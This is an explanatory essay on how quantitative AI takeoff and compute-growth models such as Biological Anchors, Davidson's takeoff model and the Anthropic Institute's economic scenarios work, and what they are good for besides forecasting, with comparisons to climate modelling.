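# What Quantitative AI Takeoff and Compute-Growth Models Are Good For If They Cannot Forecast

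## How the models turn computing power into dates and growth rates

Quantitative models of AI takeoff and compute growth use equations to turn assumptions about computing power, algorithms, investment and automation into a date for advanced AI, a length of time for its arrival, or a rate of economic growth. Most date from 2020 or later. Two of the most influential came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how soon AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Correcting a single input has moved the headline dates by years, and critics have concluded that the models cannot forecast. Whether the models are useful for anything else depends on how they work, and most of them essentially divide one number by another.

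### The basic division

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Training compute grows by multiplication, so modellers count its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP is two orders of magnitude.

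Developers can improve a system by using more operations to train it or by using better algorithms. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new training method gets the same result with half the operations, each FLOP achieves as much as two did before. Effective compute combines the two routes by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. It counts a tenfold larger training run and a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency as the same amount of progress, a strong assumption that makes the arithmetic possible.

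A parameter is a number fed into a model, such as the yearly growth of compute. Engineers also use the word for the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, also called weights. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating all of it or surpassing it. The exact start and end points depend on the model.

Now suppose that effective compute grows by the same factor every year. After *t* years the current amount has multiplied by that factor *t* times over. Setting the result equal to the amount required, and solving for *t*, gives:

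years to target = log(required compute / current compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

A simple calculation starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and ends at 10³⁵ FLOP, which Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has followed these models closely, gives as the median estimate in the best-known early report. A later post on the blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes a growth factor of 3.6 a year to the early models. The base-ten logarithm of 3.6 is about 0.556, so compute would take about 12 / 0.556, or 21.6, years to grow by the required twelve orders of magnitude. Counting from 2020, it would reach the target in the early 2040s.

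Because the date depends on the logarithm of the required compute, getting that requirement wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by only 1.8 years at this growth rate. The formula doesn't justify the 10³⁵ figure or the assumption that the growth rate holds steady for two decades. Most of the work in the early reports went into those two inputs.

### Biological Anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) set out to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, which nobody had yet done. An older tradition, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy traces to Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when a machine that powerful would be cheap. Cotra objected that a computer able to run a brain is no help without the program, and in modern AI, finding the program requires training.

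In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Filan (2021) that by transformative AI (TAI) she meant software that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She used the year when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if copies of it ran everywhere as a proxy for TAI's arrival. She knew that this date could be too late, because a collection of specialised systems might have the same effect sooner, or too early, because a shortage of training data or environments might cause delays after the compute became affordable.

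The calculation starts with the brain, which has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that one firing is equivalent to roughly one to ten FLOP, which gives a central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This figure leaves out computation inside neurons because the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the computation inside each neuron would have to be more than about a thousand times that of a synapse to dominate the total.

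Cotra then adjusted the figure. She thought a transformative model could do somewhat less than a brain does, which might reduce the requirement by one order of magnitude. She added a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be worse than natural ones (a camera is bulkier than an eye and resolves less). Her estimate for the model was therefore ten times the brain's figure, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second.

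Running a model is cheap next to training it. For training, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of weights, which she centred on 3 × 10¹⁴ by assuming the same ratio of computation to weights as in existing neural networks. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many weights. She estimated α at about 0.8 from published scaling results, so a model with ten times the weights needs roughly six times the data. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights would need about 10¹³ data points.

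H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of subjective time that must pass before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be months for learning an unfamiliar skill the way a person does, and each such period counts as a single data point. Cotra thought everything from one second to several years was plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the neural-network estimate into a short horizon (up to about a quarter of an hour), a medium one (up to about twelve days) and a long one (up to 32 years).

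Cotra also made estimates on either side of these that use biology differently. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, giving 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then raised the result a thousandfold, partly because AI models already needed far more data than people do. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system from the first neurons onward. She treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, and got 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor still assumes a model that needs as much computation to run as the brain, but it replaces the number of weights with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA and uses a horizon of one to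 32 years.

For each hypothesis, the table gives the weight Cotra assigned and the median requirement reported in *Grokking Bioanchors* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
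| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's judgement of the probability that the smallest workable training run is the size given by that hypothesis. The long-horizon network was her cautious default because it assumes ordinary architectures, ordinary data needs and no shortcuts. She thought it about 80% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. For the amount used by evolution, she raised the probability to 90%. She cited AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, which was plainly more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals even though its entire training used less computation than she estimated the animal kingdom performed in one second.

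Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% for a different reason. If it were right, a company could probably have already trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. She also included this argument in the calculation. She gave zero probability to anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, reduced the probabilities from there to 10²⁷ on a sliding scale, and left the rest unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

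The three hypotheses at the top of the table, which require the least computing power, hold 35% of the probability. Adding the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%, which puts the median near 10³⁵. Cotra told Filan that the spread around it is about 22 orders of magnitude.

The other half of the report asks what a developer could afford in each year, and for this Cotra extended three trends.

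- **Spending.** She supposed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that the figure would then double every two years. The ceiling was 1% of the GDP of the largest country, a level she took from megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
- **Hardware price.** The cost of a given amount of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after six orders of magnitude.
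- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a fixed result would halve every two to three years. The main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs by Hernandez and Brown, which found a halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could tune directly for a narrow benchmark, and nobody could yet do that for a transformative task.

To find the chance that a transformative model is affordable in a given year, Cotra shifted the distribution of compute requirements down to account for algorithmic progress, then took the share that lay below the compute the money would buy that year. She put the chance at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She counted the 10% of probability beyond the evolution anchor as no transformative AI this century.

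A hand calculation comes close to that median. In 2025, $1 billion at Cotra's assumed price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves 8.4 orders of magnitude to go. The three trends together give growth of about 2.5 times a year: 1.41 from spending, 1.32 from prices and another 1.32 from algorithms if the halving time is two and a half years. At that rate the gap closes in 21 or 22 years, around 2046. But spending hits its ceiling of roughly $400 billion in the early 2040s and can then grow only as fast as GDP. Total growth drops to about 1.8 times a year, which moves the date to 2049. Cotra's full model uses distributions instead of single numbers and curves that flatten gradually, which adds the few remaining years to reach the median.

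### What Davidson added

In Biological Anchors, AI systems improve every year, but until the required training compute becomes affordable, they do not help build their successors and their earnings do not fund the next training run. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, removed that simplification in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He also set out to estimate a different quantity, the time between AI that matters a great deal and AI that can do everything.

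He measures the time from the year when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the year when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that a worker does in their head, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to run a copy in place of every human now doing the work.

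The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson says. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world might already look transformed. He estimated that 20% would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson also discusses a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano's definition measures economic effects, while Davidson's main measure concerns capability, so the two can differ if regulation or caution keeps capable systems out of use.

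Davidson then needed to estimate the gap between the two end points and how fast AI would cross it. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, with a possible range of one to eight, and he acknowledges that the evidence is thin. GPT-3 had taken about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. A comparison of brain size with intelligence, "extrapolating heroically", suggests about two. The gap exceeds five if the last tasks need long-horizon training and the early ones don't. It shrinks if firms find it awkward to automate part of a job, because AI then has to be able to do nearly everything before it is much use. In his central case, training with 2020 algorithms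 would take 10³² FLOP to reach the 20% mark and 10³⁶ to reach 100%.

For the speed he used an identity:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson estimated a combined rate of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, counting only the money and researchers that people would put in. Much of that early growth comes from giving a single training run a larger share of the world's AI chips, so the rate falls to about 0.4 once that share can't rise any further. The average is around 0.5, and dividing four orders of magnitude by that rate gives about eight years.

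Automation is the new part. Say AI takes over half of all tasks. Human workers move to the other half and can put twice the effort into each, so output at least doubles. The AI systems may also produce far more on their half than people ever did, but the extra helps only so far as it can make up for the tasks still waiting on humans. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity of about two thirds, and for a share *x* of tasks automated it puts the boost between these limits:

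1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by about 1.25 to 2, automating 50% multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. The upper limits assume unlimited AI labour.

Training a large model takes so much more computing power than running it that anyone who can train one can also run a huge number of copies. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a sample calculation in which a training run uses 10³² FLOP over four months and running one AI worker takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A tenth of the training hardware could then run 100 million workers.

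Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, applies this logic to the whole economy and to software and chip research. At each time step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can automate. It adds the resulting AI labour to the human researchers, converts their joint effort into better software and cheaper chips, raises GDP, and recalculates how much money is available for the next run. Research gets harder as it progresses. From past data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about five doublings in FLOP per dollar but only 1.25 in software efficiency. Human investment changes pace at a point he calls "wake-up", when AI can automate about 6% of tasks and investors recognise its value.

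Modelling human investment more carefully, with bottlenecks the simple version left out, lengthens the crossing from eight years to about twelve. Letting AI do some of the work then shortens it to about five.

The last step is a Monte Carlo analysis, which accounts for uncertainty about the inputs by running the model many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges Davidson considered plausible. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the software, which Epoch wrote and put online so that visitors can enter their own values. In 10,000 runs, the median crossing took three years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the best-guess run partly because some draws set a low compute requirement for full automation, which rules out a wide gap between that requirement and the one for the start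 of the crossing. Other draws make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the feedback is already strong when the crossing begins.

Davidson's median year for automating all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the figure he gives for Biological Anchors, although he took his compute requirements from Cotra's distribution. Most of the difference comes from AI speeding up its own development and from faster growth in spending. If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner, because useful but limited systems then need less compute, so they arrive earlier and have years to help develop better ones.

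### Models with an economy inside

In Davidson's simulation, GDP grows and pays for larger training runs, but he set the growth rate of investment himself, using one rate before wake-up and another after it. He describes these assumptions as "hacky". In a third family of models, the equations determine investment, with firms or households deciding how much of their output to spend on compute based on what they expect to earn from it. The compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output buys more compute. One example is GATE, an Epoch model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places GATE in the same lineage as Davidson's model, with a compute requirement that comes from the Biological Anchors method.

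These models mainly produce a growth rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose every dollar's worth of computers and machinery yields 50 cents of output a year, and its owners reinvest 20 cents of each dollar they produce. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines then grows by 10% a year, and so does output. In an ordinary economy that can't last, because there are eventually too few workers to operate the machines and the 50 cents shrinks. If the machines also supply the labour, investment increases both together, so the 50 cents need not shrink and growth can continue. If chips also keep getting cheaper, each reinvested dollar buys more labour than the one before, the 50 cents rises, and growth accelerates.

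How much AI can raise output depends on what cannot be automated. Davidson included some tasks that only physical equipment can do. His "wild guess", as he calls it, is that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold. Further growth would require building more factories.

In Davidson's simulation of such a loop, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years a decade before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. That is growth of a little over 3% a year, which is close to normal. Five years before, the doubling time is 8.4 years, or almost 9% annual growth. It falls to 2.4 years with two years to go, and to about eight months with one year to go. Davidson considers these growth rates too high because the simulation has no delay between developing a system and putting it to work.

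## Forecasts, conditional projections and scenarios

Davidson published growth rates that he thought were too high. This was not a contradiction, because a model run is only a calculation. It becomes a forecast when someone claims that the world will turn out that way. The same run can also be presented as a conditional projection or a scenario, which are weaker claims. Critics and defenders of takeoff models often argue about different kinds of claim.

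### One calculation, three claims

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable an outcome is, all things considered. A conditional projection is a statement of what follows if stated inputs and assumptions hold. A scenario is one coherent set of inputs followed to its consequences, usually without a probability.

The simple division that put the target 21.6 years after 2020 can be read as a conditional projection. If the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP and effective compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, compute will reach the requirement around 2042. Anyone can check this conditional statement with a calculator, and it would remain true even if growth stopped tomorrow.

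To turn the run into a scenario, a modeller adds the circumstances that make the inputs consistent with one another: investors keep paying, chip factories and power stations are built on time, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and no government intervenes. She would probably present it alongside another scenario in which the chip supply stalls in 2030.

To offer the early 2040s as a forecast, she has to believe a good deal more: that the inputs are about right, that the division describes how AI progress works, and that nothing she left out matters much. If she is unsure of the inputs, she can combine many conditional projections:

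P(arrival by 2042) = sum over all sets of inputs of P(arrival by 2042 | inputs) × P(inputs)

The model supplies the first term on the right, but the second must come from elsewhere. In Biological Anchors, it came from Cotra's judgement, as the weights she gave her hypotheses. The sum also assumes that the equations are correct, so a careful forecaster adjusts the result for structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations and the factors they omit.

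Each claim fails in a different way. If the 2040s pass without transformative AI, the forecast was wrong. If that happened because investment collapsed in 2028, the conditional projection is not refuted, since its condition was not met. The scenario is not refuted if it never happens, but a critic can show that its parts are inconsistent, for instance because no electricity grid could power the chips it assumes.

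### Reasons to model other than prediction

The argument that models can be useful without forecasting is older than the AI models. *Why Model?* (Epstein 2008), a lecture by a builder of social and epidemic simulations, calls it a misconception that the goal is always prediction and lists sixteen other reasons to build models. One is explanation. Plate tectonics explains why earthquakes happen where they do, but geologists can't use it to predict the day of the next one. Other reasons are to guide data collection, bound outcomes within plausible ranges, show where the central uncertainties lie, demonstrate trade-offs and discipline policy debate.

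Epstein also argues that people who distrust models use them anyway, because anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is relying on an implicit model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. The same is true of someone who is sure that advanced AI is five years away, or fifty. Writing the model down lets other people find the assumption they disagree with.

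This is a good argument for explicit models over implicit ones, but it doesn't show that any particular explicit model is useful. Equations can make a guess look more authoritative than it is. And unless there is some way to tell whether a model is good at a given use, a modeller whose forecast has failed can simply claim that the model serves one of the sixteen possible uses on the list.

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that people should assess a model by its fitness for a particular purpose rather than by how accurately it represents its target overall. On this adequacy-for-purpose view, a model's adequacy depends on who is using it, by what method and in what circumstances, as well as on how well it matches the world. A detailed simulation that takes a month to run may be inadequate for a decision due on Friday, even if a cruder one is adequate.

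Climate scientists have applied this approach to their own models. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference paper, examines their decision to give some models in a recent generation less weight, or none, when estimating future warming. They still gave the same models full weight for some other variables.

A takeoff model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another, so each use needs its own justification. A model whose median date turns out ten years off could still be useful for finding out whether money or algorithms will be the tighter constraint. But someone who defends a model as a source of insight has to name the insight and show that the model is reliable enough to provide it.

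### Testing a conditional projection

A modeller whose model gave the wrong date can always blame the inputs. That excuse is fair only if someone reruns the model with the actual inputs and checks whether the date comes out right.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, made with 14 models published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. A projection could be wrong because its makers made wrong assumptions about how much greenhouse gas and other pollution people would emit, which nobody can derive from physics, or because the model miscalculated the warming those emissions would cause.

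The first test compared projected warming with observed warming over the same years, and 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

For the second comparison they divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. Scaling the ratio to a doubling of carbon dioxide gives:

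implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If modellers assumed greenhouse gas emissions that were too high, their projected warming and forcing would both be too high, and the error would mostly cancel when one is divided by the other. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

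The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, gave about 50% more warming than occurred over the next three decades. They had assumed more methane, and more of the chlorine-based gases that governments later restricted under the Montreal Protocol, than the atmosphere turned out to contain. The projection was a poor forecast, but its warming per unit of forcing was consistent with what happened.

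The test worked because scientists could measure both the forcing and the temperature independently of the models. For AI, researchers can measure compute, spending and hardware prices after the fact. They can't yet check the main output, the date at which AI can do all cognitive work, so they can only test intermediate results this way. Re-running an old model with newer inputs, as others have done with Davidson's, is only the first half of the procedure, because it doesn't test whether the model produces the right results from those inputs.

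### How a scenario became "business as usual"

The conditions attached to a projection can also get lost between the modeller and the reader. A prominent example is RCP8.5, one of four pathways that climate researchers adopted around 2011 so that different teams could use the same inputs. It is named for the forcing it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi et al., 2011) described it as a path of comparatively high emissions. It assumed a large population, slow income growth, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy.

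RCP8.5 stood near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios then in the literature. It was also the highest of the four pathways, and researchers used it to show what would happen without climate policy. Over the next decade many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual", which presented an extreme set of inputs as a forecast.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that reaching RCP8.5's level of forcing would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. Schwalm and colleagues (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway because total emissions from 2005 to 2020 came within 1% of it. That is weak support for its later decades, because the pathways differ much less in their first fifteen years than afterwards,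 and the dispute is about coal use after 2050.

RCP8.5 is still useful for some research. A large rise in greenhouse gases makes their effects on the climate easier to separate from natural variation, so a scientist studying how ice sheets respond to rapid warming may well want this scenario. But it is inadequate for estimating what current policies will lead to. Some readers used results from such studies for that purpose anyway, and nothing published with the numbers prevented it.

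### The argument over probabilities

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, had warned of something like this a decade before RCP8.5 existed. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it combined them with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

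In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), Schneider argued that a policymaker can do little with such a range without knowing whether 5.8°C is a serious possibility or a remote one. If the experts won't give probabilities, readers who know less will make up their own. Many will treat all the scenarios as equally likely, so the probabilities they give to high and low outcomes will depend on how many scenarios of each kind the authors happened to write.

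Grübler and Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities for physical quantities from repeated measurements, but that emissions a century ahead depend on choices people have yet to make, some of them in response to the scenarios. In their view, a figure from a panel of experts would hide that uncertainty behind false precision.

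The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's claim that readers will assign a likelihood to a scenario published without one. It doesn't show that experts in 2000 could have estimated likelihoods well. His opponents' argument is stronger for a government choosing a carbon tax than for an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall. The government's choice partly determines which scenario comes about, so a probability that already includes that choice is of little help in making it. The engineer has no such influence and needs to know how likely each scenario is.

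In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren and colleagues set out the newest climate scenarios, seven pathways that still have no probabilities attached. They lowered the top of the range because they judged emissions as high as those of the old 8.5 pathway to be implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. Ruling out an extreme is also a probability judgement, but a much less demanding one than ranking the pathways that remain. Economic models built on such pathways raise further problems. The Bank of England has also turned to scenarios.

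### The Anthropic Institute's three economies

Economists who model AI now face the same choices. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models. Readers can enter their own assumptions on a public website.

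Their model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. It puts workers into two groups: cognitive occupations such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers, and everyone else. AI affects only the first group. Five inputs describe what it does there:

- *m*, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, weighted by what they pay
- *d*, the share of those tasks that people actually do with AI
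- *a*, the productivity gain on each, in logarithms
- *ψ*, the fraction that AI does outright instead of helping a worker
- *ρ*, the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task automated

All the scenarios start from the same mid-2026 values. Korinek and colleagues set *m* at 14%, based on how people use Claude at work, and *d* at 10%, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. They assume the values for 2030.

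To a first approximation, the gain in the economy's overall productivity is:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it on 40% of those, and the log gain is 0.45, so the result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The automated fraction *ψ* does not appear, because a cheaper task adds the same amount to productivity whoever does it. It matters for who receives the money:

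change in log labour share ≈ −(1 − ρ)ψmd + (1 − σ)ψmda − (1 − σ)(0.4/0.6) × change in log cost of renting capital

The first term is the work that moves from people to machines, minus the new tasks. The second partly offsets the first, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, so the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks and take a larger share of spending. The third reflects the rise in the price of machines and computers when everyone wants them at once. In the middle scenario, the terms are about −0.068, +0.020 and −0.015, which lowers the labour share from 60% to a little over 56%.

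Output per worker equals the average wage divided by the labour share. The average wage rises by about 2% and the labour share falls by about 6%, so output per worker rises by about 8%. Most of the difference between this 8% rise and the 3% productivity gain comes from extra capital.

Unemployment comes from two delays. Wages in cognitive jobs take a year to fall halfway to the level that would keep everyone employed, and people who lose those jobs search much less effectively for work in another occupation. The three scenarios set that effectiveness at 17%, 8% and 4% of an ordinary search.

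| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI (*d*) | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each (from *a*) | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Fraction automated outright (*ψ*) | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated (*ρ*) | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
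| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

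Some of these figures depend heavily on inputs that are the same in every column. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists do not agree on how slowly wages adjust. If wages adjust at once, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario is 2.6% and their wages are 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, unemployment reaches 24% and wages are slightly higher than without AI. The supply of capital matters as much. When it responds only a third as strongly as they assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

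The model also can't show whether the extreme inputs are attainable, because the modellers enter the path of AI capability by hand. In Davidson's simulation, by contrast, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In this model, research speeds up only because a richer economy spends more on it. That extra spending adds 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme case. Any effect of AI improving itself is already part of the assumed productivity gain.

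### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which they write "are not predictions". But they did collect other people's expectations. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults questions matching the model's inputs. The firm asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

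Opinions varied widely. While 39% of respondents expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, 40% said it never would. About 30% thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49% thought it cut the time by at least half. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it could do, and a displaced worker to spend about eight months looking for work.

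The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. The median results were GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3% to 19% higher than without AI.

That closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey didn't ask respondents about growth or unemployment. The results are conditional projections from their guesses. For inputs the survey didn't cover, such as the number of new tasks, the researchers used the substantial scenario's values. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When asked about a list of eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work. When asked about their own working hours, the same group put the figure at 27%, which would make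 *m* about 17%, lower than in the modest scenario.

### Objections, and what the press reported

Eighteen economists commented on a draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the page that hosts the public tool, lists criticisms that remain unresolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers and leaves out the demand created by building data centres.

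The model also omits the effect of job losses on spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that it calculates GDP from the supply side alone. If a fifth of office workers lost their jobs, they would buy less, and other firms would cut back in turn. This omission weakens the extreme projection even if a reader accepts all its inputs, because the missing effect would be largest there.

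Nolan also reports an essay in which Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right. One is that automation would have to spread faster than it ever has. This is a doubt about an input, so a defender can reply that the scenario only describes what would follow if automation did spread that fast. Another is that demand would have to be high enough to absorb all the extra output. The same reply doesn't work here, because this doubt is about the equations used to work out what would follow.

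Korinek and colleagues argue that their inputs are measurable, so new data will show which scenario is closest to reality. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two should reveal how fast capabilities and adoption are rising. But the scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, and Axios notes that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs. By 2030 an economist could apply the climate scientists' test by entering the measured values of all five inputs into the model and comparing the resulting GDP and unemployment with the actual figures.

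Most reporters presented the results as conditional. Nolan wrote that Anthropic wasn't saying which future was more likely, Axios described "scenarios" throughout, and NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) presented the work as a tool for testing assumptions. Headlines were less careful. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) presented the scenarios as a warning. Zhao (2026) wrote in a subheading on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that labour's share of income could plunge by 15%, without mentioning that this was the extreme case. The fall in that case is actually 15 percentage points, or a quarter of labour's share.

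*Anthropic's new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (The News International, 2026) contains the clearest error. It reported that the average survey respondent "forecasts a major surge in output", although no respondent had forecast output. Its headline also used the word "predicts". Anthropic's own page adds to the confusion by inviting visitors to make their "own predictions" and then showing them the resulting economy.

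The most extreme figure was the most widely reported. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) put it in the headline and mentioned the other scenarios in the summary. Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% only in the final year. GDP rises by 40% over the three and a half years from mid-2026, an average of about 10% a year.

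## Can these models forecast? The argument and the record

The economists behind Anthropic's three scenarios declined to say which was likely. Cotra and Davidson did attach probabilities to dates, and other modellers have done so since, so readers can hold their results to the standard of a forecast. The argument that such models cannot forecast usually combines four claims:

1. Nobody knows the most important parameters well.
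2. Many different curves fit the same past data and lead to very different futures.
3. The event in question has not happened, so nobody can score the models on it.
4. Developers keep changing how they build AI, so relations that held in the past stop holding.

All four are at least partly true. A critic who finds them decisive will see the dates as simple calculations from the modellers' guesses.

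### The rate that Biological Anchors got wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten revisited Biological Anchors to find out why it had put transformative AI in the 2050s despite being right about so much. By then, most people who followed the question gave dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her estimate to 2040 in 2022.

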